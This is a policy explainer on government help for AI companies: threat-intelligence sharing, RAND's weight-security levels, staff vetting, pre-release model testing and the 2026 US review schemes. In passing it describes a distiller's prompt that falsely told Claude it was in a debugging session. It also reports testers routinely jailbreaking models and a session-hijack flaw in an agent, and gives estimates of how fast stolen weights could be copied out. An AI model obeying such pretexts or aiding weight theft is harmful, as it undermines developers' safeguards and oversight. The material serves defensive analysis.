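Few people at an AI company can receive classified briefings. An employee normally needs a government sponsor and a background check that can take months, and many AI researchers are foreign nationals, who generally can't get a US clearance. Clearing a few security managers at each major developer would be quicker than clearing whole research teams, and enough for most warnings. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre brings in company staff part-time through its Industry 100 scheme, so they can learn how the agency works while keeping their jobs. A good declassified extract is usually more useful to uncleared staff than a fuller report they cannot read.

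Privacy mainly limits what companies can give the government. Customers' prompts may contain medical questions, business plans or source code, and handing them over in bulk could break a developer's promises to customers or the privacy laws of the countries where those customers live. In the United States, federal law also restricts when some online services can give the government the contents of customers' messages without a court order or warrant. How far those restrictions cover conversations with an AI model is not settled.

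Companies can often avoid the problem by sharing the method of an attack without the conversation around it. Tom's Hardware quotes a distiller's prompt from an Anthropic report, which told Claude that it was in a debugging session and should repeat its earlier reasoning exactly. Other developers could search their own logs for that wording without learning anything about a customer. Companies could also compare scrambled account details, which would show any matches without revealing the details of everyone else. When investigators need the whole conversation to tell espionage from legitimate security research, neither method works well, and the government would usually have to seek a legal order.

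### Late and vague warnings

Accurate intelligence can reach a company too late to help. For example, if a warning about MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model had taken a week to declassify, much of the activity would already have happened. Companies usually have more recent evidence of distillation than the government does. Agencies can help more by identifying the people behind the accounts or warning of a planned break-in that has left no trace in the logs.

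Officials often make warnings vague to protect a source. A security team cannot act on a warning such as "Foreign actors are interested in AI companies." A list of internet addresses attackers use is more useful, though the attackers may already have changed them. A description of their method usually stays useful for longer. Companies could improve the warnings by telling agencies which details they need most, such as the names of front companies.

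The House defence bill would require the government to keep the ability to share technical indicators in real time while protecting classified information. Automatic sharing can deliver addresses and file fingerprints within minutes, but analysts are needed to work out what an attacker wants. Daniel told Roll Call that, because of cuts to staff and funding, CISA had sent fewer alerts over the past year and NIST now added context to only some of the software vulnerabilities it catalogues.

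## How can governments help companies secure their models?

A warning about foreign hackers helps only if the company can stop them. AI developers can hire good security engineers, but a foreign intelligence service may have spent years collecting software flaws that nobody else knows about, or learning to tamper with hardware before it is delivered. Governments with their own intelligence services can show companies what these attacks look like and help them prepare.

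### RAND's five security levels

Discussions of how well companies protect model weights usually rely on a scale from RAND (2024). Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior employees of frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. The researchers listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords and bribing staff to a military takeover of a data centre. The experts then rated from 1 to 5 how likely each method was to succeed for five classes of attacker.

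A system meant to stop a class of attacker needs a defence against every method that scored more than 1 for that class. Eight methods scored 1 for amateurs, professional hackers and large criminal groups but more for states, so a company worried only about criminals can ignore them.

| Level | Attackers the system should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | A second proof of identity at login; basic security training |
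| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers; compulsory outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Major criminal groups and insiders | Staff reach weights only through software that makes copying hard; several people must approve sensitive actions |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading intelligence services | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; vetting of investors |
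| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated storage; protection equal to that for top secret information |

The limit on outgoing data at SL4 works because the weights of a frontier model are large. If they take up 2 terabytes, a thief with a connection of 10 gigabits per second could copy them in about 27 minutes. If special hardware capped outgoing data at 1 megabyte per second, copying them would take about 23 days, which would give defenders time to notice. But a service that answers a million people at once might have to send 200 megabytes of text per second, enough to copy the weights in under three hours. On these numbers, the limit suits unreleased models better than popular products. RAND's experts disagreed fiercely about such limits, which some thought extremely useful and others thought ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

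The higher levels also require more independent layers of defence: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had a 50% chance of getting through each layer, two layers would stop 75% of attempts and eight would stop 99.6%. Real layers are rarely fully independent, because an attacker who bribes the right administrator may get through several at once.

The scale summarizes expert judgement, and nobody has tested it as a whole. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major state.

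### Why the highest level needs state help

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. One reason is that much of the necessary knowledge is secret. Several national security experts told the researchers that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by the best-resourced states had never become public. A company that studied only published attacks would therefore underestimate the threat.

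SL5 also requires things that companies cannot easily buy: chips and software from extremely reliable suppliers, and a team that keeps searching them for undiscovered flaws. Governments already run isolated networks and guarded buildings for their own secrets, though few of those networks serve millions of customers. RAND allowed an exception to complete isolation for models in public use, but said that meeting the rest of SL5 for such models needed more research.

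Cost is another obstacle. Jeffrey Ladish, a former member of Anthropic's security team, guessed that SL5 might take about a third of an AI company's budget (Ladish, 2024, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*). A company that spent this much would fall behind rivals that did not. Governments could share the cost or reward the effort. *Security* (Thiergart, 2025) suggests cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules for companies that reach SL4 or SL5.

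### Where the laboratories stand

No leading developer appears to have published an independent audit of its security level. Ladish guessed in February 2024 that most were between SL2 and SL3. In May 2025 Thiergart thought most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, though the most advanced might be starting on SL4 and some were still much lower. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry who want American laboratories to have the option of SL5 by 2028. Both know the companies well, but neither published evidence that others could check.

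The companies' own accounts describe their security measures but not how well those measures work. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had introduced more than 100 security controls, including limits on data leaving the systems that hold its weights. It designed them mainly to stop sophisticated non-state attackers, a goal that corresponds roughly to SL3. Wilkins, in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*, reports that OpenAI installed fingerprint scanners, restricted who could learn about sensitive projects, and required approval for internet connections.

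Some former OpenAI employees describe weaker security. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* reports that, according to five people familiar with the company's practices, anyone with access to its code could see the technical details of many projects. They may be describing the time before the new restrictions, or the restrictions may have covered only some projects. One person said that in August 2026 an executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work. OpenAI says it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states.

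These accounts suggest that the better-protected laboratories can resist many criminals but probably not a state that makes them a priority. This judgement is tentative, especially for 2026, because the outside estimates are old and companies have good reasons not to publish their weaknesses.

### What the US government has promised

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is the broadest American plan for helping developers. President Trump issued it in June, a week before the Commerce Department cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models. The memorandum gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies. These may include threat intelligence, joint exercises, help with vetting staff and strengthening data centres, and research that companies cannot do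 alone.

The deadline passed in early October. The agencies do not appear to have announced any partnerships under this part of the memorandum, though they may have reasons to keep them secret.

| Kind of help | What exists | What the government plans | What outside specialists propose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial attacks | CISA tests some operators of critical services | Joint "AI red-team exercises" | Tests by intelligence agencies of defences meant to reach SL4 or SL5 |
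| Staff checks | Clearances for people who need classified information | Help with vetting developers' staff | Faster checks that foreign nationals can pass |
| Hardware and suppliers | General security advice | Advice on theft by states; joint research | Much simpler AI computing systems with fewer points to attack |
| Protected sites | Classified computing at national laboratories | A roadmap for secure AI computing for government use | Commercial data centres that meet SL5 |

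### Trial attacks

A red team is a group of specialists who attack an organisation with its permission. For example, a team might pose as technicians servicing a data centre's cooling equipment, plug in a hidden device and try to reach the computers that store the weights. Only a few managers would know about the test. Afterwards the team would show the defenders what it did so they could look for points where they could have caught it.

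Private firms sell simulated attacks as a service, and RAND recommends them from Security Level 2 (SL2) upwards. A government team could also copy methods that its intelligence agencies have seen foreign intelligence services use. The Bank of England's CBEST scheme for British banks is a compromise between the two. Approved private testers use current threat intelligence to imitate likely attackers, and the regulator oversees the test.

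Such tests can reveal serious weaknesses. In 2024 CISA described one it had run on the network of an American critical infrastructure organisation, at the organisation's request. The testers got in through a hidden entry point left behind by another company after an earlier security test. They then took control of the organisation's main Windows network, and the defenders missed much of their activity.

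It is unclear whether the government plans to do the same for AI developers. The White House memorandum promises joint "AI red-team exercises" but does not specify whether these would test the companies' security. In the AI industry, "red-teaming" often means trying to get a model to produce dangerous answers, which reveals little about whether a spy could steal its weights.

Intelligence agencies might also hold back their best methods when testing a company's defenses. An agency that used a software flaw it has kept secret would risk exposing it, because the company's defenders might record the attack and ask the software maker to fix the flaw. Companies, in turn, may hesitate to let the NSA into networks that hold foreign customers' conversations. To reduce this problem, they could build a copy of the network without customer data and agree with the agency beforehand that it will report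 every flaw it finds.

### Hardware and protected sites

Spies can tamper with a computer before anyone switches it on. Edward Snowden leaked documents showing that the NSA had intercepted network equipment on its way to foreign customers and added surveillance devices. An agency that has done this knows what to look for in its own country's data centres. Some attacks are also cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

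Governments can help by inspecting components or warning companies about particular suppliers. But advanced AI chips depend on factories and suppliers in several countries, and moving all that production to the United States would take many years. Thiergart thinks developers can't wait that long. They will need extra controls that protect the weights even if some of the equipment can't be trusted.

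Protected sites already exist for government work. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to run one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. This lets government scientists use the model behind the laboratory's guards and access controls, but does not protect the copies that OpenAI runs elsewhere. The Energy Department has also chosen four of its sites for new AI data centres, mainly because they can be built quickly there and get enough power. If designed well, these data centres could also be harder to attack physically.

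Moving the researchers to a remote site would be harder. According to Thiergart, none of the leading engineers want to move to the desert, and the strict separation of projects common in secret government programmes would slow their work too much. A company could keep its weights at a remote site and let staff work on them from San Francisco through a narrow connection. This would make it harder to walk out with the weights, but attackers could still try to get in through the connection.

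### Advice from the NSA and its British partners

General Paul Nakasone, then director of the NSA, announced the agency's AI Security Center in 2023. He wanted it to help ensure that foreign actors "can't steal America's innovative AI capabilities", Breaking Defense's *NSA chief announces new AI Security Center* reports. But the centre's first guidance (NSA, 2024) was for defence contractors and owners of national security systems who use AI that someone else developed. The centre is now called the Super Intelligence Security Center. The NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* page still names those two groups when describing its purpose, although it also invites industry to become partners.

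In August 2026, NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba said the agency was discussing "access to all the models" with developers, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026). The talks concerned testing and using the models, but they could still lead to better security, because an agency that depends on a model has its own reason to protect it.

Members of the US Congress have sought more specific advice through the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act*, a bill first introduced in 2025. It would require the NSA centre to write an "AI Security Playbook" on preventing the theft of the most dangerous models. According to Congress.wiki's summary, the agency would have to consult leading developers and send Congress an initial report within 90 days and a final one within 270 days. It would also have to consider when the government might need to build its own highly secure AI systems. The bill gives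 the NSA no power to enforce its advice.

Congress included a narrower version in the annual defence act of December 2025. The US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025) requires the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI from theft by hostile states. The agency must identify weaknesses in advanced AI and the parts of the supply chain that would most help an adversary. It may work with companies that volunteer and provide computing power for the purpose. The provision sets no deadline. The NSA can issue the guidance in classified form, so outsiders may not be able to judge it.

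The same defence act directs the Pentagon to develop security requirements for companies that supply it with AI, including protection against insiders. These requirements could affect developers' behaviour sooner than voluntary guidance, because developers would have to meet them to keep their Pentagon contracts.

In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, published guidelines for secure AI development with American and other partners in November 2023. They advise developers to protect models from attackers who copy the weights directly or reconstruct a model by querying it. The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), part of the security service MI5, covers physical and personnel security. Its Secure Innovation advice, written with the NCSC, explains how technology companies can check investors, partners and staff. The advice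 is useful for a start-up without a security department, but a large developer would need much more detail to defend itself against a foreign intelligence service.

Covino and Delaney want the president to name AI and advanced computing a critical infrastructure sector and put one agency in charge of helping that sector. Besides giving advice, the agency could offer services designed for AI developers, as the Energy Department does for electricity companies.

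### Why staff are hard to vet

Technical defences do less against an employee who needs access to do their job. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk, but disagreed about how many people should have authorised access to the weights. Some thought the number should be in the low tens. This matters because a company can vet 30 people much more thoroughly than 3,000.

Google and OpenAI were already screening staff and applicants more closely by June 2024, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns*. Saxena's *Google, OpenAI Scrutinise Staff Amid Fear of China Spying* explains that some American companies use private services such as Strider Technologies, which collects data on foreign recruitment schemes and flags people for further checks. Developers also train employees to recognise approaches by spies. OpenAI gave its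 staff a scenario in which a stranger brings a child to a playground and asks another parent about work, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*.

AI companies have also hired people from the intelligence agencies. Nakasone joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and a former deputy director of the CIA advises Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *Help wanted*. Former officials bring experience, but they generally can't look up an applicant in a classified database.

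Governments can help companies vet job applicants. A government may know, for example, that an applicant's friendly former colleague now works for a foreign intelligence service. But foreign researchers generally can't get a US security clearance, so Thiergart wants a new vetting system for the AI industry that is faster and open to those who want to work for the United States.

Under California law, an employer that hires an outside investigator to check an applicant's character or associations must explain the inquiry, get written permission and offer a copy of the report. These requirements protect people from secret and inaccurate accusations, but they could also let a spy learn what investigators know. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) proposes that the government keep the sensitive evidence and give the company only a recommendation about access. That would solve the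 employer's problem, but an applicant who loses a job over secret evidence can't easily correct a mistake. A fair scheme would need an independent official who could see the evidence and hear an appeal.

### Foreign researchers and the China Initiative

About 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad, according to a 2023 CSET estimate cited by Just Security. But some Trump administration officials see employing Chinese nationals as a security weakness. Before the June 2026 executive order, officials reportedly considered barring foreign employees from frontier models altogether, but dropped the idea after companies objected.

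The United States has some experience with suspecting people because of their links to China. The Justice Department ran its China Initiative from November 2018 to February 2022 to fight economic espionage. In December 2021, *MIT Technology Review* counted 77 cases with 148 defendants, nearly 90% of whom were of Chinese heritage. Only 19 cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Many others involved academics accused of not disclosing Chinese funding or positions.

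About a quarter of the defendants had pleaded guilty or lost at trial by then. That figure makes the programme look weaker than it was, because some cases were still open and some defendants were abroad. Prosecutors also won important cases, including one against Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer sentenced to 20 years for trying to steal aircraft engine technology. But several cases against academics collapsed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in 2021, and prosecutors dropped their charges against Gang Chen of MIT a year after his arrest.

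The harm went beyond the people prosecutors charged. In a 2023 survey of 1,304 academics of Chinese descent in the United States, 72% said they did not feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. People with strong feelings may have been more likely to respond, and not everyone who thinks about leaving will go. Still, the numbers are high enough to worry any employer who depends on these researchers. When the Justice Department ended the programme, it said it had found no bias in the prosecutions but acknowledged that grouping cases under this name had created a harmful perception of unequal treatment.

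Most of the cases concerned universities, not AI companies, so they are only indirect evidence of what a crackdown on AI laboratories would do. FAS, an American science policy organisation, plausibly suggests that when officials reject a project because of a researcher's affiliations, the researcher still has the idea and now has a reason to look for money elsewhere, perhaps from a foreign government. Similarly, an AI engineer who leaves an American laboratory takes years of experience with them.

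### Vetting by access and conduct

Just Security recommends checking people according to what they could take or damage. This approach adapts the technology control plans that defence and semiconductor companies have used for decades, which specify who may see controlled information and under what safeguards.

| What the employee can do | Checks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work without sensitive access | Immigration status and government lists of restricted people |
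| Query unreleased models, or test models for weapons or hacking skills | Also regular travel to certain countries, and contacts or financial ties there |
| Move raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards | Also a detailed questionnaire, a review based on government clearance standards, and continuing checks |

The company would also log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs. Recording who opened which file is enough in most industries, but an internal model can generate sensitive information that was never in a file.

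The case of Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of hiding a recorder at OpenAI, illustrates why conduct matters. He is a Saudi citizen, so a check aimed at Chinese nationals would have missed him. According to The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says*, he has also been a permanent US resident since 2020, so deemed-export rules would not have restricted his access.

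The FBI says that Alfozan used an AI tool for about a month to look up meeting-room calendars. According to a court filing that NDTV describes, he also searched for information about executives visiting Saudi Arabia and was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for an AI venture. OpenAI found the device about two days after someone installed it, and said it had no sign that he had taken weights or code. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to illegally intercepting communications, and prosecutors have not charged him with spying for a foreign government.

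Vetting by conduct also has limits. Suspicious behaviour may appear only once a theft is under way, and a well-trained spy will try to behave normally. A foreign government could also threaten an honest employee's parents, which is the best reason for considering foreign ties at all. But people with family in China will naturally travel there and keep in touch, so even checks that ignore nationality will affect them more than others. Companies can limit the unfairness by asking about foreign ties only for the most sensitive jobs, and by discussing visits to relatives with employees rather than treating them as evidence of disloyalty.

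Some restrictions based on nationality will remain as long as export law requires them. A Chinese researcher may need a licence to work with controlled technology, and US policy is to refuse licences for military technical data to Chinese nationals. Just Security suggests excluding such researchers from certain weapons-related tests but not from frontier models generally. The company would lose much less talent than under a general ban, but would have to explain clearly why some colleagues can't join a project.

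### China's travel limits

China worries about losing its own researchers and secrets. In 2025 the authorities reportedly advised leading AI founders and researchers not to visit the United States. By May 2026 they had begun requiring some leading AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Officials chose people by their importance to the country as well as their rank or employer.

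The travel limits have since widened. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that in September China issued rules allowing exit bans on citizens it considers a danger to industrial or technological security. Later that month, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, Bloomberg's sources said that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission to travel, even for short trips. Much of this comes from anonymous sources, so it is hard to know how many people the limits affect.

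Limits on Chinese engineers' travel make it harder for foreign companies to hire them or for foreign spies to approach them at conferences. The limits don't protect against hackers or employees who leak files from home. They may also encourage ambitious engineers to leave China early, before officials consider them important enough to restrict. American laboratories could recruit some of them if the engineers have reason to believe the United States won't treat them as suspects.

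## How does government access to models before release work?

Attackers and defenders usually get a new AI model on the same day. If the model is good at finding software flaws, a criminal can use it to look for a way into a hospital's network while the hospital waits for its software supplier to write a patch. Early access gives defenders a head start. Government specialists can measure what an adversary could do with the model, and the people who run hospitals, banks and power grids can use it to find flaws in their own software before attackers do.

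Companies can arrange early access themselves. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave vetted partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview to search critical software for flaws. Anthropic also warned that rival laboratories could have comparable models within a year, possibly without safeguards. The US government's later scheme closely resembles Project Glasswing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models*. Intelligence agencies can contribute what they know about which systems foreign hackers are preparing to attack.

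Officials who test an unreleased model also learn what a foreign spy would gain by copying it, so they can judge how much help to give the developer's security team. But every tester is another person who could leak something.

### The American testing agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American testing agreements in August 2024, with the US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration renamed CAISI in 2025. CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI entered their agreements on 5 May 2026.

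By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models not yet available to the public, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently give the centre versions with reduced or no safeguards. A tester who asks an ordinary version to attack a bank's network may learn only that it refuses. Without the safeguards, the tester can find out whether the model is capable of the attack, which matters because a foreign state that stole the weights could train the refusals away.

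Specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow tests in classified environments, where testers can compare a model's answers with a real weapon design or a flaw that only the government knows about.

The companies get free expert criticism. In 2025 CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a web browser for its user. An attacker who combined them could take control of the agent's session and act as the user on websites the user had logged in to. OpenAI said the attack worked about half the time and that the company fixed the flaws within one business day.

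The public learns much less. NIST's announcement gives the number of evaluations but no results, and the government does not appear to have published the agreements themselves. In June 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on a White House directive to CAISI, which Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* portrays as seriously weakening the centre. The Associated Press later reported that CAISI no longer publishes its research, which fits that account.

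### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no legal power to demand a model. Leading developers agreed at a summit in 2023 that governments should test models before release, but in April 2024 *Politico* reported that most had not yet given the institute early access.

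Access later improved. In November and December 2024 the British and American institutes published joint tests of a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1. They compared each model with older ones on hacking, biology and software tasks. The British testers routinely got past the Claude model's built-in safeguards with publicly available jailbreaks.

In December 2025 the British institute reported on trends across more than 30 models. It had found ways past the safeguards of every system it tested, but doing so was getting harder. For two models released six months apart, the time experts needed to find a jailbreak that worked for a wide range of biological questions rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. The institute did not name the two models or publish the jailbreaks, so readers could see the trend without learning how to get past the safeguards.

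| | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Can it demand a model? | No | No |
| Main subjects | Risks to national security, the security of AI systems, foreign competition | Hacking and weapons risks, safeguards, loss of human control, effects on society |
| Publication | Joint reports in 2024; has reportedly stopped publishing its research | Regular technical reports |
| Funding | About $10 million a year | About eight times as much |

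Britain is in a weak position because most of the companies it wants to test are American. In August 2026 it was unclear whether any foreign government would count as a "trusted partner" with early access under the new American scheme, and the British government did not answer questions about it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* whether the scheme prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The US government had barred foreigners from two Anthropic models in June, which showed that it was willing to restrict access abroad. British testers can therefore lose access even if the developer wants to cooperate.

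### Executive Order 14409, step by step

The June 2026 order added a second American route for government access to models before release, focused on hacking. An early draft would have made review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. In May, President Trump withdrew a later draft with a 90-day period, partly because the period was so long. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

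The process starts with a benchmark, a set of tasks that officials use to compare models. Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified one. Suppose it consists of 50 copies of real computer networks, and officials decide that a model qualifies as a covered frontier model if it breaks into at least 20 of them without human help. A model that breaks into only 12 would stay outside the scheme. The real tasks need to be secret for security, and also because a developer could otherwise train a model on them and make its score meaningless.

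The director of the NSA decides whether a model is covered after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Under the Federal Register text, agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see how its model performed.

The government's review lasts up to 30 days and comes before the release to other trusted partners, so it may end long before the public release. A developer that finishes a model on 1 March might let officials test it until the end of the month, give it to partners in April and release it to the public in May. The order sets no limit on the partner stage, so that stage could last longer than the government's review.

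One aim of choosing the partners jointly is to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Another part of the order encourages access for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. But a small bank with two technicians may struggle to use a frontier model, and would probably benefit more if a large software supplier used the model to fix the products the bank relies on.

The government's access is subject to rules on confidentiality, cyber security, insider risk, intellectual property, use and disclosure. But the order doesn't specify whether officials receive a copy of the weights or query the model on the developer's computers. Querying is safer for the developer because a spy inside the government would have no copy of the weights to steal. However, officials may not want to enter secret information into a company's system, so tests that use such information may require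 a copy on a classified network. The developer would then depend on the government's security as well as its own.

Just Security argues that the administration would have needed an existing statute or a new one from Congress to lawfully impose mandatory licences, even if the order had no clause on them. The order also gives companies no rights they can enforce in court, so a developer whose secrets leaked during a review would need another legal basis to sue the government.

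### Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws

If AI models find flaws much faster than people can fix them, someone has to decide which flaws to fix first. The order therefore gave the Treasury 30 days to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators. The White House announced it on 14 July as Gold Eagle. Participation is voluntary, and the early focus seems to be on banks, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*.

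Gold Eagle's software checks incoming reports of flaws and removes duplicates before CISA opens a case in its existing disclosure system, as ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) explains. Without coordination, if three companies used different models to search the same payment program and found the same flaw, the program's maintainers would receive three long reports and have to work out that they describe one problem. Companies can keep using their own arrangements for reporting flaws.

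The White House said at the launch that Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and prioritise flaws, according to EIN Presswire's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination*. It did not say how many flaws had been fixed as a result. A central collection of unfixed flaws would be a very attractive target for foreign spies, so the clearinghouse needs strong protection and should keep each flaw secret for as short a time as possible.

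### The framework of August 2026

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but would not reveal its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Nvidia staff also attended. Only participating companies may see the details, and the government had still not published the framework in mid-October.

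OpenAI, Anthropic and Google saw a draft and sent joint comments, according to a *Politico* report cited in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*. They wanted to keep running A/B tests without government interference during development, and the White House agreed. In these tests, a developer gives different versions of a model to different groups and compares the results.

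The framework also reportedly excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is hard to justify on security grounds, because a developer can withdraw a closed model or add safeguards after release but can't recall an open one. Review before release therefore matters more for open models. The best argument for the exclusion is probably that open models have so far been less capable than the best closed ones. But a capability threshold would have left them out anyway, and the exemption will still apply if they catch up.

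Dent (2026), in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*, reported that OpenAI had said in June it would let the government review its models. The clearest known case of such a review since August is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed that the administration had reviewed the model before release and called the process productive, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*. He said the review was not mandatory, "But we of course did it." The case shows that the process can work quickly enough for a major release. Neither OpenAI nor the government appears to have published the results or explained whether the review changed anything, so the case does not show whether it made anyone safer.

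### From secret nuclear knowledge to a working filter

Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) produced a more concrete result. Anthropic wanted to stop Claude from helping people build nuclear weapons, but it didn't know which details were dangerous. The NNSA knew these details but couldn't reveal most of them, and Anthropic didn't want to give the government its customers' conversations.

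Anthropic's partnership with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began in April 2024. For about a year, NNSA staff tried to get dangerous answers from Claude models in a secure environment, according to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*. They then listed signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons from an ordinary one about energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic's team.

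Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into categories, much as a spam filter sorts email. To test it, the company generated more than 300 artificial prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly, and Anthropic refined it and repeated the process, without either side having to share what it most wanted to protect.

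The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms on the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were right. These figures are enough to work out the share of harmful prompts in the test, h:

0.948h + (1 − h) = 0.962, so h ≈ 0.73

If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags almost 4% of harmless conversations would have about a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them, so the test can't rule out a fairly high rate of false alarms. That rate matters because almost all real conversations are harmless. If the classifier wrongly flagged just 0.1% of a million harmless conversations, Anthropic would have 1,000 false alarms to sort through.

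The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic tried it on part of Claude's real traffic. During a period of tension in the Middle East, it flagged people who were only discussing the news. Anthropic reduced the problem by having another system summarise several flagged conversations together, which gave enough context to recognise them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

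These are Anthropic's figures for its own product, though the NNSA helped check the labels. The method could work in other fields where officials know which details are dangerous, such as chemical weapons. Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum. Like Anthropic's other filters, the classifier does not cover a stolen copy of the model.

### The September accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord. It is more about whether companies can control their own models than about foreign theft. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. The controls should cover dangerous capabilities and keep models from hacking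 into systems they have no permission to use.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) notes that the companies were already doing, or had promised to do, some of what it called for. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that self-policing should be trusted so much.

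Officials met the companies on 3 December to set dates for these promises, CNA (2026) reports. By 31 December the companies are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for the controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they aim to have held a board committee meeting. Outsiders will be able to see whether the companies announce these steps on time, but how well they can judge the controls will depend on what the auditors publish.

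### Does the framework need to be secret?

Few critics object to testing itself. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that the government may reasonably review models with advanced hacking skills before release, but objects to officials doing so without published thresholds and deadlines or a clear way to hold them accountable. She notes that export rules have long included public thresholds for encryption and computer hardware, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. Officials could likewise publish a rough measure, such as the computing power used in training, so developers know when to expect a review.

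Campus Technology partly defends secrecy on the grounds that detailed tests of hacking ability could help attackers evaluate and improve their own systems. This is a good reason to hide the test questions, but not the name of the deciding official, the time limit or the way to appeal. Computing power is also a poor guide to hacking skill, because a smaller model with good tools can beat a larger one. But a public computing-power threshold doesn't need to be very accurate if it only determines when companies should contact the government.

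On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain publicly how it classifies models, whether independent experts take part and how a developer can appeal, with any secret details in a separate annex. They also warned that unpredictable restrictions on American models could push businesses and foreign governments towards Chinese ones.

### Who gets early access

A company that gets a powerful model a month before its rivals can fix its software first and perhaps build new products. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told *The Register* that a government role in choosing partners could let officials punish companies they are in conflict with. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a hypothetical administration that secretly gives early access to its own party but not the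 opposition. There is no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would struggle to detect it.

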